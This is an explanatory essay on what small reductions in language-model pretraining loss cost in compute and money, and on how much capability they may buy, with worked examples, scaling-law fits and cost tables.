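# What small reductions in language-model loss cost, and how much capability they buy

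## What loss measures, and the argument about its last small reductions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are usually words or parts of words, and each model works from a fixed list of them. Developers train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts, and a lower loss means better prediction.

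Since about 2020, developers have lowered loss largely by using more computing power, or compute, and each further drop has taken far more compute than the one before. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the loss of 13 of its models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted a line to these figures and estimated that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a better predictor, and that most other methods only harness it. If he is right, a few hundredths of loss may matter a good deal.

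### The loss of one sentence, by hand

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, so "chocolate" gets a probability based on "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

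| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The last column adds up to 12.206, and dividing by four tokens gives a loss of 3.05. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. In symbols, for a text of N tokens:

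loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Researchers also call the average loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the average loss. The perplexity in this example is about 21, the same as if the model had given equal probability to 21 tokens each time. If it had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the loss would have been 2.88 and the perplexity just under 18. For very small changes, each fall of 0.01 nats in the loss means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose by about 1 per cent.

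With base-2 logarithms, the same sum is in bits instead of nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the sentence's total is 17.6 bits. Stored normally, as 23 one-byte characters, the sentence takes up 184 bits. A compression program that used the model's probabilities could shrink it to about 18 bits, which is why Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as two words for one thing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), similarly describes loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text.

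Measuring loss in bits per byte also makes it possible to compare models that use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and a model gives the first part a probability of 0.0125 and the second 0.8. These multiply to 0.01, so this model predicts the sentence exactly as well as the earlier one. But the same 12.206 nats are now spread over five tokens instead of four, so the loss per token drops to 2.44 and the perplexity falls from 21 to 11.5. Dividing the total by the length of the raw text gives both models the same loss, 17.6 bits over 23 bytes, or 0.77 bits per byte.

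This problem may affect published figures. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used held-out text (text kept out of training) from its own software code, and code and prose differ in how predictable they are. Interpreting a loss figure therefore requires knowing both the text and the tokenizer used.

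### What happens after pretraining

The loss that the companies publish describes a model partway through its training. The long first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict its body of text, and the result is called a base model. A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce three more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Post-training covers all later training, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer, and a model that first writes out a long chain of reasoning uses a great deal of it.

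In Raschka's rough account, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness (the software around the model, with its tools and files) lets the model apply it. Pretraining loss measures only the knowledge. Kaplan stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and Mowshowitz complains that it misses at least half the picture.

Researchers test what a finished model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. Any one benchmark can separate models only over a narrow range of capability, since weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume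 that each model has a single number for its capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat when the model is far too weak, steep when its capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, and flat again near the top. They fitted all these numbers together to results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

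On the current index, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026 scores about 162.5. Like Celsius, the scale has no natural zero, so this difference does not mean that the later model is 8 per cent more capable. Ho and colleagues also concede that a single number over-simplifies, and that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without improving it generally.

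### Scaling laws and the floor under the loss

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs to predict the loss for a given model size, amount of data or amount of compute. It is mainly useful for planning. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit the curve, and predict fairly well what loss a much larger model will reach before paying to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 OpenAI paper that made these curves famous, found smooth trends that held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The trends were also very flat, with ten times the compute reducing the loss by only a modest percentage.

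Training can't remove all of a language model's loss, because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", a writer might put "chocolate", "you", "this" or many other words, and no model can always predict which. Researchers call this unavoidable part irreducible loss, and the rest, which more compute or better methods can remove, reducible loss.

A record of fair coin tosses illustrates the split between irreducible and reducible loss. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for each side, which gives an irreducible loss of 0.693 nats per toss. A model with a loss of 0.75 on such a record can therefore improve by only 0.057. If further training brings its loss down to 0.72, its total loss has fallen by 4 per cent, and its reducible loss by more than half. A small drop in total loss can thus be most of the improvement that was still possible. Nobody can observe the irreducible loss of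 real text directly, so researchers estimate it from the shape of the fitted curve, and the estimate changes with the kind of text.

### The last few wrong tokens

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a concise case for small reductions in loss in his 2024 article *How scaling changes model behavior*. He acknowledges that builders put in "vastly more physical infrastructure work" for smaller reductions. But he thinks these reductions "could be disproportionately valuable", because the last few tokens that a model still gets wrong can decide whether it solves a hard problem.

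Lambert's reason is that small improvements compound. A long answer depends on many tokens being right, much as a working chip depends on hundreds of successive manufacturing steps. He suspects that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are gains in reliability more than in raw intelligence. He also reports that larger models show more nuance than smaller ones with similar benchmark scores, though he expects the difference to be hard to measure, which leaves "intuition and analogy" as evidence. His essay relies on these and contains no experiment that links a drop in loss to a problem solved.

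The arithmetic behind the claim is still sound. Suppose a correct proof of 1,000 tokens depends on one token, where the right substitution has to appear. An older model gives that token a probability of 0.1, a newer one gives it 0.9, and the two models agree everywhere else. The newer model is nine times as likely to get past that step, but its average loss per token on the proof is lower by only ln 9 divided by 1,000, or 0.0022 nats. That is a tenth of the reduction OpenAI's models made on their own test text in a typical year before 2026.

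The newer model could also have lowered its average loss by the same 0.0022 by learning that this author prefers "hence" to "so", and average loss would not show the difference. The argument therefore also has to assume that a fair share of each late reduction comes from tokens where the choice has consequences, which is an empirical question that arithmetic can't settle.

It is also imprecise to speak of tokens that a model gets "wrong", because loss measures only how much probability the model gave the true token. If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.49 and a false one 0.51, its loss on that token is a modest 0.71 nats, but it will still write the false token if it always picks the most likely one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result. For a broad class of models, if there is any sequence that the model predicts accurately and confidently,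 there must be another on which its perplexity is very low although its prediction is wrong. The theorem does not show that such sequences are common in practice.

Lambert wrote when the drops in loss were getting smaller, and that part of his account is now dated. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That rate is per year, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that chart, we can't tell whether a given drop now takes less compute or OpenAI has simply used more.

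### Ord's reading of the same curves

The philosopher Toby Ord looked at scaling laws a few months after Lambert and was struck mainly by how much compute each improvement takes. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he calls them proof of "poor but predictable scaling", because halving the loss in the 2020 data took about a million times as much compute. He doesn't think inference compute avoids the problem either. OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, with charts showing accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, both in training and in answering. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by the same factor again.

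Ord measures the gains against the whole loss, including the part that no model can eliminate. The same gains are larger as a share of the reducible loss, though they still take a lot of compute.

Lambert and Ord agree that returns are poor when measured in loss. Ord adds that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures do. He explains the enthusiasm of laboratory leaders by saying they saw that costs could rise a thousandfold and still be within reach of a large company, with a possible prize big enough to justify them. Lambert looks for the compensating value inside the task, in the token that decides a problem, while Ord looks for it in the market and the wider world.

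### Three meanings of "disproportionate"

That difference matters because "disproportionately valuable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The argument can mean that capability rises faster than loss falls, but that is almost too easy to satisfy. Suppose a model's loss drops by 2 per cent while its score on a programming test goes from 20 to 40 per cent. The score has doubled, the failures have shrunk by a quarter, and the reducible loss may have fallen by a fifth. Whether the gain is out of proportion, and by how much, depends on which of these one compares. A serious test needs a stated scale for ability and a set of models whose loss and scores are both known. It must also separate the effect of loss from everything else that improved in the meantime, which is a substantial correction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open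 weight models improve 52%*, used a loss measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, and estimated that the ECI scores of models with downloadable weights rise about half as fast at a fixed loss as they do at the leading edge of such models.

The argument can also mean that each later drop in loss adds more capability than an equal earlier one. This is a stronger claim, and large gains alone do not establish it. If loss goes from 2.0 to 1.9 to 1.8 while a score goes from 20 to 40 to 60 per cent, both drops produce large gains, but the second gain is no larger than the first. If the scores were 20, 30 and 60, the claim would hold. It must fail eventually on any single benchmark, because the S-curve flattens near the top. The evidence therefore has to come from several models spread over a wide range of loss, on tasks where the best of them can still improve. The ECI is awkward to use for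 this because its spacing depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shape, and a different assumption would stretch some intervals and shrink others.

Finally, it can mean that the gain is worth more than it costs. Judging this depends far more on training bills, prices and what users do with the better model than on test scores. A drop in loss that raises success on a task from 50 to 51 per cent could pay for itself if a billion people need the task done, while a rise from 10 to 90 per cent could lose money if nobody will pay for the task. Lambert was confident that the next generation of models would have a lower loss, but added that this did not mean the laboratories knew how to earn a return on them.

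## How much compute a given drop in loss takes

Whether a drop in loss is worthwhile depends first on how much compute it takes. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Ord's essay for Forethought gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training GPT-3 and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, roughly 70 times as much.

### The 2020 law and the million-fold figure

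Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and compared their losses. (This is the same Jared Kaplan who is now at Anthropic.) When they matched model size to the compute available, the losses followed a power law, a formula in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

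L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 per cent.

Ord's figure of a million comes from this exponent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as much compute, because 2^20 raised to the power 0.05 is 2. The 2020 chart shows the same relation, with loss falling from 6 nats to 3 as compute rises from roughly 10^13 to 10^19 FLOP. Ord also defines accuracy as one divided by loss, which means the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

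The formula relating loss to compute in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) predicts a loss close to zero if compute grows large enough, which no model of real text can reach. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must eventually level off. They also noticed that, past some point, their law for compute predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows. The two curves cross at about 1.7 nats and 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten in compute, and they offered 1.7 nats as a rough guess at the lowest possible loss. GPT-4's training run used about twenty times as much compute as that. At 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 1.5 nats, which is below their guess.

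### A law with a floor in it

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is from having too little training text. Most people call this the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it.

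Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. So C = 6ND, and for a fixed budget a bigger model means less text. To find the best split, replace D with C/(6N), differentiate with respect to N, and set the result to zero. That gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

which means that one per cent more parameters and one per cent more tokens would now lower the loss equally. Solving for the two quantities gives

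N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

When these go back into the law, both shrinking terms turn out to fall as the same power of compute. The result is the short form that Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, uses:

L = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α+β)

Only the part of the loss above E follows a power law.

The fitted α and β are close to each other, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that this keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant as compute grows. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. The 2020 advice was a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion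 parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart and refitted the law. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for print had made the fit worse still. The reported error bars were so narrow that they would have needed some 600,000 training runs. The published constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20:

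L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For this fit, κ is 0.178 and K is about 2,710. The fit puts Chinchilla's loss 0.157 nats above the floor and Gopher's 0.182 nats above it, so splitting the same compute budget better between parameters and training data lowered the loss as much as multiplying the budget by 2.3 would have.

### What each tenfold increase buys

The table applies the corrected fit to budgets from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP, each split between model size and training data to minimize loss. The last column shows the factor by which a developer would have to multiply compute to lower the loss by another 0.01 nats.

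| Training compute (FLOP) | Training tokens | Total loss | Reducible loss | Drop from the row above | Compute multiple for the next 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 | | 1.9 |
| 10^26 | 16 trillion | 1.880 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 2.6 |
| 10^27 | 50 trillion | 1.859 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 4.7 |
| 10^28 | 155 trillion | 1.845 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 12 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so each drop is about a third smaller than the one before. The first drop, 0.032 nats, is only 1.7 per cent of the total loss. A drop of fixed size takes much more compute as the loss falls. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats takes 9 × 10^24 extra FLOP from the first row and about 10^29 from the last, some 13,000 times as much.

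These figures are a long extrapolation. The largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, over 3,000 times smaller than the budget in the first row. The values also apply to one collection of text and one tokenizer, so they aren't directly comparable with the losses that companies publish for their own models. The shrinking pattern is more reliable than the exact values, which are given to three decimal places.

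None of this means that scaling has stopped working. A short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, suggests using "diminishing returns" only for results worse than the known power law predicts. By that standard, the table shows no diminishing returns, since every row follows the power law.

### From a million to about fifty

Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute (2^(1/0.178)). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the Chinchilla form to another collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal, and got 0.353 for both. With those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes 51 times the compute.

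Estimates of the compute needed to halve the loss differ, at fifty times as much or a million, mostly because of the floor, the level below which the loss cannot fall. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and notes that Chinchilla's applies only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. A pure power law, with no floor, fitted to the same data has an exponent of about 0.05, which gives the figure of a million. The same training runs therefore support either figure, depending on whether one halves the reducible loss or the total loss.

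At current scale, only one of the two is possible. Halving the total loss in the table's first row would bring it to 0.96 nats, below the estimated floor of 1.82, so on this fit no amount of compute would be enough. In *The Race to Efficiency*, Lu (2025) uses an exponent of 0.048 and no floor, and calculates that cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 nats would take about 3,000 times the compute. Both losses are below the floor estimated for the text behind the corrected fit.

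As with the coin tosses described earlier, it is better to measure the reducible part of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues point out that adding random tokens to every text would raise every model's average loss without changing what the model has learned. If the loss rose by 2 nats, an improvement from 2.0 to 1.9 would become one from 4.0 to 3.9, which is half as large in percentage terms but still the same share of the reducible loss.

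Ord also points out that the Chinchilla curve flattens even on logarithmic axes, and he takes this to mean that scaling is worse than a power law. That is true of total loss. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) explains that a power law plus a floor has to flatten in this way, and leaving out the floor makes the fitted exponent much too small. The flattening is therefore not evidence that compute has become less effective at reducing the loss above the floor.

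Subtracting the floor of 1.7 from the 2020 chart's two endpoints still leaves a figure far above fifty. The reducible loss falls from 4.3 to 1.3 for a million times the compute, or about 3,000 times per halving. Those runs were much smaller, and Hoffmann and colleagues faulted them for using the same number of training tokens and the same schedule at every model size. That probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Even a fiftyfold increase in compute is only a little less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and each further halving takes the same multiple again.

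### Why the floor is hard to find

The reply to Ord depends heavily on the value of E, which nobody has measured. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is a third of the reducible loss in the table's first row and slightly more than the entire reducible loss in the last row.

An error of that size greatly changes the estimate of how much compute a further drop in loss takes. With the floor at 1.817 and κ at 0.178, lowering a model's loss by 0.05 from 1.912 takes about 70 times the compute. If the floor is really 0.03 lower, it takes 18 times, and if it is 0.03 higher, over 4,000. A proper refit would narrow this range, because a lower floor usually comes with a smaller exponent. The original Chinchilla constants, for example, have a floor of 1.693. With them, each tenfold increase in compute from 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP would lower the loss by 0.043,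 0.030 and 0.021 nats in turn, about 40 to 50 per cent more than in the table. But because their exponent is smaller, halving the reducible loss would take 88 times the compute instead of 49.

Over the range of a few hundred small runs, a lower floor with a slow decline looks almost the same as a higher floor with a fast one. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this ambiguity affects predictions. They used the standard method to fit the law to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of that spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial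 example, where they could prove that two fits were within 1 per cent of the best possible, the factor was still 75.

Researchers also disagree on the shape of the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla form predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated in compute. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted both the Chinchilla form and a rival formula called Farseer to its training runs on code. The Chinchilla form gave a substantial floor, while Farseer gave one near zero. The paper leans towards the near-zero floor, on the grounds that a long enough passage usually occurs only once in a corpus, so only one continuation ever follows it. I find this unconvincing for new text, because a passage that occurs only once could still have continued differently, and a model predicting an unseen document has to allow for that.

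*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of public models, measured with only short stretches of text as context, to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 base model, one of the best recent models, reached 0.638. By that estimate, about 7 per cent of its loss is reducible, compared with 5 per cent in the table's first row. As a check, the paper also tries a floor equal to Kimi K2's own loss, in which case none of that model's loss on this text would be reducible.

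### When the text runs out

The table assumes fresh text for every row, and the supply of text is growing far too slowly to provide the 155 trillion tokens that the last row needs. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), each year the amount of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold.

If the supply of text is fixed, the third term of the Chinchilla law, which depends on data, becomes a constant added to the loss floor. For a developer who has 15 trillion good tokens and uses each once, the corrected fit implies that this term stays at 0.032 nats, however large the model. This hardly matters at 10^26 FLOP, because the best split between model size and data calls for only slightly more text. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP then lowers the loss by 0.017 nats, instead of 0.021 with unlimited text,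 and going from 10^27 to 10^28 lowers it by 0.008 instead of 0.014.

Developers can also train on the same text several times. The Chinchilla law can't describe this, because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, it treats a repeated token as if it were new. The 2023 study of data-constrained models replaced D with an effective amount of data:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

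U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and the total can never exceed 16, however many passes are made. The first few repeats are therefore almost as useful as fresh text. Four passes over 15 trillion tokens would provide enough data for the 10^27 row.

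In this formula more passes never make a model worse, but in practice they can. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and predicts new text less well (overfitting). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest version the penalty is P × R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats (R) and with the size of the model relative to the text (N/U). The paper then tested both laws with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Following the Chinchilla law meant training a model of 700 million parameters for ten passes, which reached a perplexity of 20.4. The new law led to a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached 17.7, a loss 0.14 nats lower for the same text and compute.

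Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go on a fixed amount of text if compute is unlimited. With 200 million tokens, the usual recipe got no lower than about 3.75 nats before overfitting set in. They then used about 30 times the normal weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. With this change, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. A model with 1.4 billion parameters came within 0.04 nats of that limit, so making it larger could reduce the loss very little. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. The usual recipe would have needed about five times as much text to match that.

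*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) treats the Chinchilla curve and this kind of data limit as two ends of one law, with developers moving from the first towards the second as their compute grows faster than their supply of text. Near the data limit, reducing loss further depends mostly on new text or on methods that learn more from existing text. But the experiments behind this are tiny by current standards, and it is uncertain exactly when a shortage of text would start to affect large developers.

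### Better methods: the constant or the exponent

A better training method can lower K, the constant in the short form of the law, which has the same effect as multiplying the compute by a fixed factor at every scale. Or it can raise κ, the exponent, and then the advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10^22 FLOP but has an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.178. The old method would need 2.3 times as much compute to match the new one run at 10^25 FLOP, and 5.4 times as much at 10^28. With the new method, halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute instead of 49 times.

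Ord holds that better algorithms have changed only the constant. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training old and new designs at a range of sizes. He seems to be right about most of the changes made to language models since 2017, because a modern Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) and one without those changes improved at nearly the same rate. But the Transformer's own advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew as the target loss fell. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Switching from the 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's also helps more at larger scale, though it does not change the exponent. The team extrapolates that these two changes make up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the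 efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023. Their Transformers had at most 29 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation too.

There are theoretical reasons to expect that the exponent will be hard to improve. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's networks determine it, and that data and design details affect only the constants. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) traces the exponent for limited data to properties of the text, in particular how quickly extra context makes the next token more predictable. Kim and colleagues' results with data-saving recipes are consistent with this. As the amount of text grew, the recipes' losses all fell at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, so the best recipe should keep a roughly constant advantage.

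*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports better exponents from enlarging a model during training. It also cites earlier work on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and whose advantage over ordinary models is predicted to grow with compute. Such results deserve some caution, because it is hard to establish a slightly better exponent from a few small runs. If one of them holds at 10^26 FLOP or more, the later rows of the table will be too pessimistic. A better constant would instead lower every reducible loss in the table by the same percentage, and each further tenfold increase in compute would still remove only about a third of what remained.

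## What the compute costs in money

A frontier training run, one of the largest of its time, now costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database of models up to July 2026 and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Each estimate includes the cost of energy and a share of the chips' price, based on how much of their working life the run used. The estimates are uncertain, partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute a run took.

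Estimates of the growth rate also differ. Tenfold growth in a little over three years is about a doubling each year. An older Epoch AI study of 45 frontier models found growth of 2.4 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 times. The recent record may show slower growth because data are missing, or because the largest runs really did grow more slowly.

### A price for 0.01 nats

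Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Turning that into a price for compute takes some further assumptions:

- The $38 billion wears out evenly over five years, so the centre costs $8.5 billion a year in all.
- One gigawatt powers the equivalent of a million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity.)
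- An H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves 40 per cent of that, which is typical of large published runs.
- The chips are never idle.
- Interest, staff, experiments and failed runs are left out.

The centre then delivers about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year at $6.7 million per 10^25 FLOP, or roughly a dollar per H100-hour. The table applies this price to the previous section's four budgets, with the same drops in loss.

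| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Extra cost over the row above | Drop in loss from the row above (nats) | Average price per 0.01 nats | Price of the next 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $6.7 million | | | | $6 million |
| 10^26 | $67 million | $61 million | 0.032 | $19 million | $110 million |
| 10^27 | $670 million | $610 million | 0.021 | $290 million | $2.5 billion |
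| 10^28 | $6.7 billion | $6.1 billion | 0.014 | $4.3 billion | $77 billion |

The average price of reducing loss by 0.01 nats rises about fifteenfold with each step, because the extra compute costs ten times as much and produces a drop in loss that is a third smaller. An error in the price of compute would change every row by the same factor, so the fifteenfold increase would stay the same.

The price looks about right. At that price, GPT-4's training run would cost $13 million on today's hardware. Chips gave about a quarter as much performance per dollar when GPT-4 came out, if the trend since then held throughout, so the run would have cost about $50 million then. That is consistent with the record cost of a training run, which has since grown tenfold to hundreds of millions of dollars. Writing off the data centre over three years instead of five would raise all the prices by 60 per cent,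 and borrowing the $38 billion at 5.75 per cent would add about 15 per cent.

The estimated drops in loss are less certain than the dollar costs. With the original Chinchilla constants, which put the minimum achievable loss lower, the average prices would be $14 million, $200 million and $2.9 billion. The price in the last row is probably too low, because it assumes more fresh text than developers are likely to have.

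### Experiments, staff and data centres

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares to the public. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, including $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of that year, including $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff.

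These figures for research compute don't separate final runs from experiments and abandoned runs, but a $400 million run would have used only a tenth of Anthropic's research compute for 2025. Final runs together may take a larger share, because a company trains several models a year. Simply multiplying the table's prices by ten would be misleading, because developers also use experiments to find methods that make later runs cheaper.

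Spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, shows $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This expense was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 3x per year. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, treats these OpenAI figures as reported rather than filed.

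At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the table's 10^28 run would cost two months of the company's compute spending. Lowering the loss by another 0.01 nats would cost almost two years of that spending.

Data centres require far larger sums, which companies must commit years ahead. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing lists more than $895 billion of planned spending, most of it on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put this year's AI capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. These buildings and chips also serve customers,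 so only part of the money goes towards lowering loss.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which halves the cost of a given amount of compute every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

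Better methods and data have probably helped more, but nobody knows by how much. In a newsletter essay, Epoch AI defines software progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. The essay's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50 times, though its author says the guess could easily change. Published estimates for pretraining run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ord's essay for Forethought used an earlier Epoch figure of three times a year.

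The range is so wide mainly because there is little good data. An estimate needs the release date, training compute and measured capability of many models, but developers often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. One approach picks a score and plots how much compute successive models needed to reach it. Each line may rest on a handful of models, and some lines have implied gains of 30,000 times a year. Another approach fits a statistical model to all the data, so the answer depends on that model's assumptions. One such study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

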